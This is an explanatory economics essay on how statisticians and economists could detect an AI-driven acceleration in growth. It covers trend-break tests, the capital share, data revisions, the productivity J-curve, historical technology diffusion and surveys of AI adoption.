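Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* found no decisive evidence of transformation in July. Its May reading had graded seven series neutral, three mild and two strong. The difference is the grade for real interest rates, which was neutral in an earlier version. Both versions describe rates as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range. In the earlier version, Phil Trammell, an economist on the project, commented that there was still little sign of rapid automation in macroeconomic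 data.

### What a strong grade means

To grade a series, the researchers fit a straight trend to its values, typically from 1997 to 2019, and measure how far the series usually deviates from the trend and how long the deviations last. They use these estimates to simulate many possible paths after 2019, then compare the latest one-year average with the simulated values. A result at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence, one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild, one between the 20th and 80th as neutral, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory.

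The simulated paths fluctuate around the old trend's 2010 value instead of continuing the trend. A capital share that had been rising by 0.2 percentage points a year and kept rising at that rate would be about 3 points above its 2010 level by 2026, so it could earn a strong grade without accelerating. The researchers chose this method partly because they count a trend's persistence as evidence. That makes sense if transformation is a slow process that began long ago, but it means that a strong grade doesn't show a change of regime. They describe both series with strong grades as continuing their historical upward trends.

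A series with no trend and no real change would still have a 20 percent chance of earning a mild or strong grade, so an average of 2.4 out of twelve such series would earn one. Six series earned one in July, which is more than luck alone would usually produce, but several of them were already rising before 2019. The series also overlap, since software appears in two of them.

The energy series have a different weakness, which is that rising electricity generation might show that firms are building data centres but not that those data centres are raising output elsewhere. The researchers expect rapid automation to need a lot of energy even if computers become more efficient, but the potential efficiency gains are enormous. By Nordhaus's rough calculation, the power needed for a given amount of computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, one of the first electronic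 computers.

### Would the capital share move first?

In Nordhaus's model, the capital share rises a long way over decades before growth reaches 20 percent, so a rising share with ordinary growth might be an early sign of acceleration. But the share can rise for other reasons. Nordhaus counts all income other than labour compensation as capital income, including depreciation, royalties on minerals, the income of the self-employed and the value of living in one's own home. He cites research suggesting that housing and measurement errors explain a substantial part of the increase. Capital's share of income equals its contribution to output only under competition. If firms gain market power and raise their profit margins, the share rises even though machines can do no more than before.

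With a gap of 10 points and an elasticity of 1.25, a capital share of 40 percent should rise by about 0.48 percentage points a year in the model, close to the actual trend of 0.47 that Nordhaus found. The match is probably a coincidence, because output in the model would already be growing by at least 4 percent a year at that stage, about twice the US rate.

Capital's share of income can also stay fairly low while automation advances a long way. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did most private-sector tasks by 2023, but capital still received less than half of income, because cheaper machines lower its share while newly automated tasks raise it. A stable share therefore doesn't prove that little automation is happening.

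Nordhaus's date of about 2100 is less certain than the direction of his results. If the gap and the elasticity stay the same, a straight line is a fair approximation, because the capital share in the model rises by roughly half a percentage point a year from 40 to 80 percent. But advanced AI would probably change both. It could make effective capital grow faster, and it could make capital a better substitute for labour by letting it do tasks that only people can do now. The next table shows how many years the capital share would take to rise from 40 to 80 percent.

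| Effective capital grows faster than labour by | σ = 1.1 | σ = 1.25 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year | 197 | 90 | 36 |
| 15 points a year | 131 | 60 | 24 |
| 30 points a year | 66 | 30 | 12 |

A straight-line forecast thus assumes that the acceleration it is meant to test for won't happen. Nordhaus's data also end well before the current generation of AI. His extrapolation is best read as an estimate of how long the singularity would take if information technology kept changing the economy as it did between 2000 and 2015.

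Very fast growth might not require a capital share near 80 percent, either. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15 percent in 2030 while labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, leaving capital with only 55 percent. Capital's share rises 15 percentage points in about four years, roughly eight times as fast as in the trend Nordhaus extended. The rise would be noticeable, but it would happen at the same time as growth accelerated, so it would give only months or a few years of warning.

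If AI speeds up research instead, the capital share may hardly change before growth accelerates. Nordhaus acknowledges that faster invention is a separate mechanism for growth, but his model leaves it out. He doubts it because productivity had not accelerated and because models of this kind rely on unattractive assumptions, especially that research has no diminishing returns. But Jones's idea production function allows for diminishing returns, and in the earlier illustration AI researchers still raised the growth of ideas to 6 percent a year.

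If AI automates research first, productivity could accelerate before the capital share rises much, the reverse of the order in Nordhaus's model. Research employs a small part of the workforce. If researchers earn 2 percent of national income and AI replaces all of them, the capital share would rise from 40 to only 42 percent, even if all of that income went to the owners of the AI systems. That is about as much as it rises in four years of Nordhaus's trend. TFP growth could meanwhile have tripled or more. The capital share would rise further only later, as firms used the new inventions to automate other work.

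## How do statisticians detect a break in trend growth, and how long does it take?

Faster invention could raise productivity growth before the capital share moves much, so economists also need to recognise a new trend in the productivity figures, which are very noisy. Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), found that US labour productivity outside farming had grown by an average of 2.3 percent a year since the Second World War. But quarterly growth, expressed as an annual rate, had a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points, and in 43 percent of quarters it was above 5 percent or below zero.

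A structural break is a date at which the parameters of a statistical model change. Here, the relevant parameter is average growth. The two breaks economists have studied most closely are in US productivity growth, which was close to 3 percent a year from 1948 to 1973, about 1.5 percent until 1995, and about 3 percent again for roughly a decade. Economists took years to recognise these changes, though both look obvious today.

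### Testing a known date

The simplest method is the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow. A statistician chooses a date in advance, fits one average growth rate to the whole period, and then fits separate averages before and after the date. Two averages always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce. If only the average changes, the test statistic is:

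F = (difference between the two averages)² / (variance of that difference)

Without a break, F exceeds 3.84 only 5 percent of the time in a large sample.

*Tracking the New Economy* (Kahn and Rich, 2003) gives the figures needed to apply this test to the 1973 slowdown. The standard deviation of quarterly growth was 4.19 points in the 104 quarters from 1948 to 1973 and 2.99 points in the 88 quarters from 1974 to 1995. If the noise is independent from quarter to quarter, the variance of each period's average is the squared standard deviation divided by the number of quarters. The variance of the difference between the two averages is the sum of these, 4.19²/104 + 2.99²/88, or 0.27. Average growth fell by about 1.4 points, so F is 1.4²/0.27, or about 7, and the slowdown passes the test easily.

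The productivity revival after 1995 is less clear. In its first five years, productivity grew about 1.3 percentage points faster than in 1973–1995, with a standard deviation of 2.53. The same calculation gives an F-statistic of about 4, which is barely enough to detect a break.

### Searching for the date

Economists chose 1973 after noticing that growth had slowed and looking for the date of the break. Anyone who tests many dates will often find a "break" in pure noise. If a statistician ran 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level on data without a break, the chance of at least one false positive would be 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20). Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the risk is smaller, but still well above 5 percent.

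The Quandt–Andrews test corrects for searching across dates. Richard Quandt proposed calculating F at every candidate date and keeping the largest value, and in 1993 Donald Andrews worked out how large that maximum tends to be when there is no break. The resulting thresholds are much higher than those for a known date (Hansen 2012, *Structural Breaks*, lecture slides). For a test of a change in one average over the usual range of dates, the 5 percent threshold is about 8.7 instead of 3.84. By the rough calculation above, F for the 1973 slowdown would be a little below this threshold at the conventional date, though another date might give a higher F. For the revival, F would be well below the threshold after five years.

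Statisticians usually leave out the first and last 15 percent of the sample when they search for a break, because an average based on only a few quarters is unreliable. In quarterly data from 1947 to 2025, the last 15 percent covers almost 12 years, so they could not use the standard test to look for a break after early 2014. That excludes the whole period in which large language models have existed.

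*The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) reviews these methods and applies them to labour productivity in durable-goods manufacturing, which makes long-lasting products such as cars and machinery. The data are monthly and run from March 1947 to April 2001, according to Quantargo's *US Labor Productivity*. That gives about 650 observations, but measuring every month instead of every year adds little information about average growth over those 54 years. The sector includes computer makers, so its trend could break well before the whole economy's does, or even if the whole economy's never does.

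Even a clear break can be hard to date. Eo and Morley (2015), in *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence sets for the timing of structural breaks*, developed a method that produces a set of plausible dates instead of a single one. The set includes every date at which a break would explain the data nearly as well as a break at the best-fitting date. If the change is small compared with the noise, the set contains many dates.

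A test for a single break can also miss breaks that cancel each other out. US productivity grew by 2.9 percent a year from 1947 to 1972, 1.5 percent from 1973 to 1996, 2.9 percent from 1997 to 2006, and 1.6 percent from 2007 to 2022. If we look for one break at the start of 1997, average growth is about 2.2 percent before it and 2.1 percent after it, which hides the faster growth from 1997 to 2006.

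Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published a solution in 1998. Aptech's *Structural Breaks*, a guide from a statistical software company, gives their general model. If only average growth changes, it reduces to:

growth in quarter *t* = δⱼ + noise

Here δⱼ is the average growth rate in period *j*. For a given number of breaks, a computer finds the dates that minimise the sum of squared deviations from the period averages. The statistician can start with no breaks and add one at a time until another no longer improves the fit by more than chance would. Each period must have a minimum length, so Bai and Perron's method is also of little use for detecting a change in the last few years.

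### Switching between fast and slow growth

A regime-switching model treats the economy as moving between a high-growth and a low-growth state, with a certain probability of switching each quarter. Economists can't observe the state directly, so the model estimates the growth rate in each state and the probability that the economy is in it. It updates that probability with each new figure, so the estimates run through the latest quarter.

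Suppose growth averages 1.3 percent in the low state and 2.9 percent in the high state, the rates in Kahn and Rich's 2006 version, and quarterly noise has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. An economist puts the probability of the high state at 10 percent, then sees a quarter of 4 percent growth. That growth rate is 1.4 times as likely in the high state, so the probability rises to 13 percent. If growth ran at exactly 2.9 percent every quarter, the probability would take about 31 quarters to rise from 10 to 90 percent, ignoring the chance of another switch. Halving the noise would cut that to about 8 quarters.

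Kahn and Rich reduced the noise by adding two series, real pay per hour and consumer spending per hour worked. In standard growth theory, both have the same long-run trend as productivity, because competition ties pay to what workers produce and households base their spending on the income they expect over many years. The three series fluctuate differently in the short run, so a change that appears in all of them is more likely to be a change in trend. Kahn and Rich also included hours worked, with the long-run trend removed, to separate out the business cycle.

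The added series made a large difference. With data up to 2002, the full model gave a 97 percent probability of being in the high-growth state. A version with only productivity and hours gave about 50 percent, even after six years of faster growth. Adding pay helped more than adding consumption.

But the full model also gave more false alarms. Using only data up to each date, it put the probability of a return to fast growth at 72 percent in 1977, 82 percent in 1986 and 67 percent in 1992. With later data included, those probabilities fell to 10, 8 and 5 percent. Kahn and Rich checked whether they had fitted the model too closely to past data, and found that it still forecast productivity better than the smaller version.

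Advanced AI could also break the link between pay and productivity. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls so quickly that pay per hour would grow about 7 percentage points a year more slowly than productivity. A model based on the two moving together could then give misleading results.

### When economists recognised the changes

The 1973 slowdown went unrecognised for years. *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (Williams, 2026), a speech by the president of the New York Fed, traces the trend growth estimates of the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president. The estimates drifted down through most of the 1970s and fell sharply only in 1979. Many economists believe that policymakers overestimated how fast the economy could grow and so kept interest rates too low, which contributed to double-digit inflation.

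By 1997 some commentators had announced a "new economy", though few based this on statistical analysis. In 2000 the economist Robert Gordon attributed about half of the acceleration in productivity to the business cycle and much of the rest to the technology industry. According to Kahn and Rich, it took the 2001 recession, when productivity kept growing fairly strongly, for most economists to accept that the faster growth would last.

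This slowness seems to have been mostly a reasonable response to noisy data. Williams applied a simple statistical filter that revises its estimate of the trend slightly after each surprise. The filter's estimates stayed close to those of the Council in the 1970s and of professional forecasters over the past 35 years.

Kahn and Rich argue that their model would have detected the pickup in growth faster in the 1990s. They ran it on the data available each August and found a distinct rise in the probability of fast growth by 1998. By 1999 the estimates were almost the same as those made with hindsight. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a different model and got a less decisive result. With data ending in 1997, the estimated probabilities of fast growth were rising for both labour productivity and TFP, but the result was still far from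 certain, even though the data included later revisions.

Kahn and Rich designed their model after the 1990s revival, so the next slowdown was a better test of it than the revival was. From mid-2005, weak pay growth raised the model's probability of a return to slow growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then revised pay growth upwards, and by November 2006 the probability was below 5 percent. Kahn and Rich called the episode a false alarm. But *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (Kahn and Rich 2011) dated the return of slow growth to 2004. The original warning had been correct, and the revised data had moved the probability in the wrong direction about two years after the slowdown began.

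The New York Fed no longer updates the model. The last reading on its page is *Productivity Remains in Decade-Long Growth Slump* (June 2018), and the page directs readers to an outside website that carries updates after each official productivity release. Kahn and Rich still use the model. In the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), they and Alexander Cline estimated a 41 percent probability of the high-growth state, using data up to the third quarter of 2024.

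### Revised data and hindsight

That reading also depended heavily on revisions. In August 2024 the model still indicated slow growth. In September, statisticians revised the US national accounts back to 2018, raising average productivity growth since late 2019 by 0.21 percentage points a year, growth in consumption per hour by 0.28 points and growth in pay per hour by 0.35 points. These revisions and one more quarter of data raised the probability to 41 percent. The revisions to pay and consumption may have mattered more than the revision to productivity.

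Productivity estimates are especially prone to revision because statisticians calculate them from other estimates, such as output and hours. In *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (2025), Goto, Jacobs and van Norden compared 408 successive releases of US output per hour and 32 of total factor productivity, and found that large revisions often come more than five years after the first release.

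Goto and colleagues also measured how much uncertainty about a year's trend growth falls as more data arrive. The table gives the remaining error variance as a percentage of the error variance when economists have data only up to the previous year.

| Information available | TFP | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to the previous year | 100% | 100% |
| The model's parameters as well | 92% | 97% |
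| All releases of data for the year itself | 78% | 67% |
| Twelve more years of data | 36% | 26% |

More reliable data for the year itself would therefore remove less than a third of the uncertainty about its trend. Data from later years help more because they show whether the change lasted. But the typical error is the square root of the variance, so even after twelve more years, the error for output per hour is about half its original size.

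The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic forecasts for Congress, has had the same problem. It first put underlying TFP growth in 2010 at 1.2 percent, later cut this to 0.6 percent, and in 2021 raised it to 3.0 percent. The official figure for actual TFP growth in 2010 stayed around 3 percent. The estimates of underlying growth changed because the office changed its view of how much of the actual growth came from the recovery after the recession.

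### How many quarters does a test need?

Imagine that productivity growth has risen by *d* points, and quarterly growth has a standard deviation of *s*. After *n* quarters, average growth has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. A one-sided 5 percent test detects a rise when the average is more than 1.645 standard errors above the old rate. To have an 80 percent chance of this, the true rise must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.49 in total. Setting *d* = 2.49*s*/√*n* gives:

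*n* = (2.49 × *s* / *d*)²

Halving the rise therefore makes the test take four times as long. The next table uses Kahn and Rich's standard deviations for three periods.

| True rise in annual growth | Quarters if *s* = 2.53 (from 1996) | Quarters if *s* = 2.99 (1974–1995) | Quarters if *s* = 4.19 (1948–1973) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 159 | 222 | 435 |
| 1 point | 40 | 55 | 109 |
| 1.5 points | 18 | 25 | 48 |
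| 3 points | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 points | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With noise of 2.99 points, a one-point rise in trend growth takes about 14 years to detect, and a three-point rise takes about a year and a half. A rise of 1.5 points, the top of the range for most economists, takes about six years. A rise of 0.07 points, Acemoglu's figure, would take more than 2,800 years.

The formula underestimates how long it takes to detect small changes because it assumes that we know the old growth rate exactly. If we have to estimate that rate from 88 earlier quarters, a one-point rise takes about 150 quarters to detect instead of 55, while a three-point rise still takes only about 7. The formula also assumes that we know when the rise began. If we have to search for the date, the gap must be almost 3 standard errors instead of 1.645, which more than doubles the wait. Finally, the old rate is the wrong baseline if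 TFP growth is additive, as Philippon proposes.

Another assumption is that the noise is independent from quarter to quarter, but productivity usually weakens in recessions and surges in recoveries, so several strong quarters in a row may have the same temporary cause. Many of Kahn and Rich's false alarms came during recoveries. Checking repeatedly also produces false alarms. An economist who applied the one-quarter version of the test to every new figure would announce a break about once every five years, even if trend growth had not changed. An eight-point rise would therefore need a few quarters of confirmation, especially after the extreme swings of the pandemic.

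Even so, such tests would detect explosive growth within about a year. They might never detect a modest level effect. By the end of a 10 percent gain spread over ten years, the test would have only about a two-in-three chance of having detected it. Gradual acceleration is also hard to detect at first. On the accelerating path described earlier, the test would not reach an 80 percent chance of detection until the eighth year, when growth would already be above 5 percent.

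### Why a break doesn't reveal its cause

A break test uses only growth rates and dates, so it can't distinguish between causes that operate at the same time. The 1973 slowdown began in the year of the first oil shock, but the timing alone does not show that expensive oil caused it. The test can also detect a "break" when average growth has changed gradually, so the change may not have been sudden.

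Economists need more than the date of a break to find its cause. In the 1990s debate, Gordon and others disagreed about how far the productivity gains extended beyond the technology industry. Kevin Stiroh found in 2002 that productivity had also accelerated in other industries through their investment in information technology. His finding is much stronger evidence that computers were responsible than the date of the break is.

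A break in the 2020s would also have several possible explanations. The Cleveland Fed's commentary lists remote work, an increase in new businesses, recovery from pandemic supply problems, and AI. Kahn, Rich and Cline thought AI was unlikely to have contributed much by late 2024, because firms had only begun to adopt it.

A break also doesn't show that faster growth will last. The revival of the 1990s raised annual productivity growth by about 1.4 percentage points for roughly ten years, which left productivity about 15 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Growth then returned to its earlier slow rate. Kahn and Rich's model correctly identified a high-growth state, but the revival ended up looking like a level effect, a one-time rise in the level of productivity.

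## What can growth data show before a technology has spread?

Computers were also slow to raise productivity growth. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and US productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. People who expect a lot from AI can therefore respond to flat growth figures by saying it is too early to tell. They may be right, but the same response could excuse almost any disappointment. How convincing it is depends on how long earlier technologies took to raise productivity growth and how far AI has spread.

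### Steam, electricity and computers

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates that steam added at most 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth before 1830. Steam's contribution peaked at 0.38 points a year between 1850 and 1870, and railways accounted for more than two-thirds of that. These estimates include both investment in engines and railways and the savings as steam power became cheaper.

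Steam had not spread very far. In 1830 British steam engines supplied no more power than waterwheels and made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital. A horsepower of steam cost a textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £8 by 1870, after engineers had learned to build reliable high-pressure boilers. Crafts estimates the delay after Watt's invention at about 80 years in this working paper and about a hundred in the published version, Crafts (2004). Both figures fit a peak between 1850 and 1870.

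Electricity took about half as long. Thomas Edison introduced central power stations for lighting in 1881, but at the end of that decade electric motors provided less than 0.5 percent of the mechanical power capacity in US factories. Their share was about 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904 (David 2000, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*). It passed 50 percent around 1919. By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, it had reached about 78 percent (Devine 1983).

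Many early electric motors barely changed how factories worked. Owners used each one to turn a shaft that drove a group of machines through belts, much as a steam engine had done. The larger gains came when owners gave every machine its own motor. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the others. Switching rarely paid while the old factory was still usable, so most firms waited until they were building a new one.

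David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that TFP in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades and then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the cause must have been widespread. David and Wright credit the combination of electricity and a change in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labour better. The surge was much weaker outside the factories, and TFP in the private economy as a whole rose by about 2 percent a year over the decade.

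Solow's remark came 16 years after the microprocessor was introduced. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compared the puzzle with the slow start of electric power. Computers provided well under 1 percent of the services of US business equipment in 1979. Their share in the late 1980s was roughly comparable to the share of electric motors in factories at the start of the 20th century.

Crafts also used growth accounts by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, to compare steam with computing.

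| Technology and period | Contribution to labour productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|
| Steam, Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain, 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain, 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| Steam, Britain, 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| Steam, Britain, 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computing and telecoms, US, 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| Computing and telecoms, US, 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| Computing and telecoms, US, 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

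On these figures, computers were already contributing more to growth when Solow made his remark than steam ever did. US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which historians of steam cannot do, but Crafts estimates that this explains only about 0.2 points of the difference. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), Crafts had already described computing's contribution before 1995 as relatively large, and suspected that the real paradox was why people expected so much more.

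Computing provided half of the 1.36 percent annual growth in US labour productivity between 1974 and 1990. The total was low because growth from other sources had collapsed, and David objects that the small stock of computers does not explain that collapse. So a technology can contribute substantially to growth without a visible rise in the total if growth from other sources falls at the same time.

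### The productivity J-curve

A second explanation for disappointing figures is that the statistics miss some of what firms produce while they reorganise. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. If the firm assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, output falls to 90. Statisticians record a 10 percent drop in productivity because they don't count the better way of working that the ten employees are producing. When the ten return to their old jobs and output reaches 103, statisticians record a rise of 14 percent. Part of that rise is the return on an investment that never appeared in the accounts.

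Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, built a general model of this error. Measured productivity first understates the true gains and later overstates them, so a graph of the error dips and then climbs, like the letter J. For one type of capital, the error in annual growth is:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (growth of I − growth of K)

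Here I is measured investment in the new technology, z is the price of a unit of it, and Y is output, so zI/Y is the share of output that goes into this investment. K is the stock of the new capital. λ (lambda, with a different meaning from before) is the full value of a unit, including the training and redesign that go with it. If each dollar of AI equipment requires three dollars of this hidden investment, λ/z is 4 and the first bracket is 3.

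The sign of the error depends on whether AI investment is growing faster or slower than the stock of AI capital. Suppose measured AI investment is 1 percent of output and grows by 40 percent a year while the stock grows by 30 percent. Official figures then understate TFP growth by 3 × 1 × 0.10, or 0.3 percentage points. Some years later, investment is 3 percent of output but grows by only 5 percent a year, while the stock grows by 15 percent. The figures now overstate TFP growth by 0.9 points. Once investment and the stock grow at the same rate, the error in the growth rate disappears, even if firms continue to make hidden investments.

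Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the hidden part by comparing companies' stock-market values with their recorded assets. A dollar of research capital was associated with roughly two to three dollars of market value, and they treat the excess mainly as hidden investment. This is reasonable if investors value companies correctly. In a bubble, though, researchers using this method would count excessive optimism as capital. They could also mistake monopoly profits for the benefits of good organisation.

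In their published article, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) conclude that US TFP at the end of 2017 would be 15.9 percent above the official level if hidden investment in computer hardware and software were included. In a revised abstract, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004. The official figures therefore understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. They also understated it before 2004, so the J-curve can explain at most 0.3 points of the slowdown that followed, in which US labour productivity growth fell by more than one point.

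The estimate for AI is weaker. US GDP growth was 0.55 percentage points a year lower in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007, and 0.55 percent of 2017 GDP was $107 billion. Companies made $26 billion to $39 billion of measurable AI investments in 2016. In the 2018 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment per measured dollar would account for the whole shortfall, which they considered plausible. But a steady $107 billion a year of hidden investment would reduce measured GDP growth only in the first year. To take 0.55 points off growth every year for seven years, hidden investment would have to rise by about 0.55 percent of GDP each year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubted that AI explained much of the shortfall before 2017, and in the revised abstract they described its effects as "small but growing".

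### Free and improved goods

GDP can also miss benefits that go straight to consumers. It values most products at what buyers pay, so a free chatbot that helps someone plan a holiday adds almost nothing. Similarly, if a $20-a-month subscription becomes twice as useful at the same price, real output should rise, but it will do so only if statisticians record the improvement as a fall in price. David gives the example of airline telephone lines that began taking reservations around the clock, which benefited travellers but did not change measured output.

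Unlike the hidden investment in the J-curve, these benefits do not appear in GDP later. GDP leaves out less of the benefit when people use free AI tools at work, because if a tool helps a company produce more of what it sells, GDP includes the extra sales.

GDP may miss more growth as a new technology arrives. David argues that companies often use an invention first to offer new or better services, which are hard to measure, and only later to cut the cost of existing ones. But this affects a comparison of growth regimes only if GDP misses more than it used to. If it has always missed half a point of growth a year, the true trend is higher than 2 percent, but there has been no break. Chad Syverson, who helped develop the J-curve, found in 2017 that unmeasured digital benefits were probably too small to explain the productivity slowdown.

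### The arithmetic of slow diffusion

Even with perfect statistics, a technology that few people use can't do much for growth. Suppose a technology will eventually make the economy 15 percent more productive, and that the gain so far is proportional to *a*, the share of its eventual uses that people have already adopted. New technologies often spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The standard equation is:

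growth of *a* per year = *k* × *a* × (1 − *a*)

The left-hand side is the yearly change in the share itself, not its percentage growth. Adoption takes ln(81)/*k* years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, so *k* is 0.22 if that rise takes 20 years. The technology then adds 15 × 0.22 × *a* × (1 − *a*) percentage points to annual growth. The next table compares this technology with one whose eventual gain is three times as large.

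| Adoption | Years after reaching 5 percent | Added growth, 15 percent gain | Added growth, 45 percent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 3 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| 25% | 8 | 0.62 | 1.85 |
| 50% | 13 | 0.82 | 2.47 |
| 75% | 18 | 0.62 | 1.85 |
| 90% | 23 | 0.30 | 0.89 |

At 5 percent adoption, the two technologies differ by 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. Under the earlier detection formula, detecting that gap would take well over a century of data. At the midpoint, they differ by 1.6 points. The added growth fades in the second half of the table, so a return to the old growth rate would not mean that the technology had failed.

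The real delay could easily be longer, because the calculation assumes that each new use pays off immediately, which early electric motors did not. David also points out that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on TFP growth only after adoption passes 50 percent, since each further saving is then a larger fraction of the remaining costs. US manufacturing followed this pattern, although he warns that the match may be a coincidence.

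### Where is AI on the curve?

Surveys give very different estimates of AI use. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them. The Census Bureau asks a representative sample of US firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. The consultancy McKinsey asks mostly large companies around the world whether they use AI in any part of the business, including marketing. In a third survey, individual workers answer questions about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The last row of the table repeats the range for working hours from Narayanan's slides.

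| What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services, mid-2025 | about 9% |
| The same, firms with at least 250 employees | 14.9% |
| Mostly large companies using AI in at least one function, 2024 | 72% |
| US workers who had used generative AI, 2024 | 40% |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 0.5–3.5% |

These figures can all be correct because they count different things. A corner shop counts as much as a company with 100,000 employees in a survey of firms, and a count of workers doesn't separate a programmer who uses AI all day from someone who once asked a chatbot to shorten an email. Employees may also use AI without their managers knowing. The figures probably understate use in late 2026, because most are more than a year old and use was growing quickly. McKinsey's figure for generative AI alone doubled from about one-third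 to two-thirds between 2023 and 2024.

What flat growth data would mean depends largely on how adoption is measured. If 40 percent of workers using AI meant 40 percent adoption, AI would be near the middle of the adoption curve, where even a 15 percent gain adds about 0.8 percentage points to annual growth. Hours of use are a better measure for this calculation, because a worker can produce more with AI only while using it, but they must be compared with the eventual total. If AI is now used in 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, adoption is 1 to 7 percent complete if that share eventually reaches half, and 5 to 35 percent complete if it reaches only a tenth.

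People who expect AI to do more eventually must think it is at an earlier stage of its spread now. Economists who disagree about AI's potential will therefore also disagree about how much growth to expect today, even if they accept the same survey results.

### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope?

Direct evidence on productivity was still thin, so Baily and colleagues asked what kind of invention generative AI is. An invention like the light bulb has only a level effect, meaning a one-time rise in productivity. One like the dynamo, or electric generator, also leads people to invent new products and ways of working, which brings a series of overlapping level effects. One like the microscope makes research itself more productive, and they expect this kind of invention to raise growth for longer.

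They checked generative AI for the three features of a general-purpose technology to decide whether it resembles the dynamo. The evidence of wide use was mixed, as in the surveys above. Adoption was rapid in some occupations, especially programming, but many firms saw no application for AI in their business. They listed coding assistants, software that drafts clinical notes, and agents that carry out several steps on their own among the inventions it has prompted. The evidence was clearest for continued improvement, as better algorithms had halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. To compare AI with the microscope, they looked at how it helps researchers observe, analyse, communicate and organise their work, and at patents, companies' earnings calls and the questions people ask AI systems.

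"Generative AI at the Crossroads: Light Bulb, Dynamo, or Microscope?" concludes that generative AI has the characteristics of both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and an invention that improves research, like the microscope. The paper calls this encouraging but makes no forecast from it. Earlier information technology, including older forms of AI, contributes to the existing growth trend, but that contribution is fading. Generative AI has to make up for that decline before it can push growth above the trend.

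Comparing AI to the dynamo does little to show whether growth will leave its old path. Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of 16 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to the internet, and seven of them had their first impact during the 150 years of steady US growth. David and Wright worry that such lists have grown too long, since history may be too short to contain so many separate revolutions. A resemblance to the microscope would matter more, but only if AI kept raising research effort, and we can't establish that from a list of its present uses.

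### How much flat data should change our minds

We can use the diffusion example to work out how strong flat data is as evidence. A likelihood ratio compares how probable an observation is under two hypotheses. If it is close to one, the observation gives us little reason to prefer either. Suppose economists watch growth for three years and call it flat if it averages less than one point above the old trend. Quarterly noise has a standard deviation of 2.99 points, as in 1974–1995, so the average over 12 quarters has a standard error of 0.86 points.

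| Adoption during the three years | Chance of flat data, 15 percent gain | Chance of flat data, 45 percent gain | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5% | 84% | 73% | 1.1 |
| About 50% | 58% | 4.4% | 13 |

If someone starts out considering the two gains equally likely, three flat years at 5 percent adoption should raise their probability for the smaller gain to 53 percent. If adoption were 50 percent instead, the same three years should raise it to 93 percent. Flat data are therefore only weak evidence against a large effect while use is low, but become strong evidence as use spreads.

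Strong growth is also only weak evidence for the larger gain at this stage. At 5 percent adoption, the chance of three years of growth at least one point above trend would be 27 percent with the larger gain and 16 percent with the smaller one, a ratio of about 1.6. This is one reason to be cautious about claims that the gains have already arrived.

Slow diffusion does not excuse every optimistic forecast. A 45 percent gain spread over a few decades is large but far from explosive. If someone predicts growth of 10 percent within two years and growth stays ordinary over that period, the prediction is wrong, because its deadline did not allow for slow diffusion.

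### Could the appeal to lags ever fail?

In 1990 David, who popularised the comparison with electricity, thought it showed that people were giving up on computers too soon. He did not think it showed that a surge would come, or when, because firms and governments could still take a different path. The comparison can explain why the data are flat, but it gives no prediction unless its supporters set a deadline for the surge.

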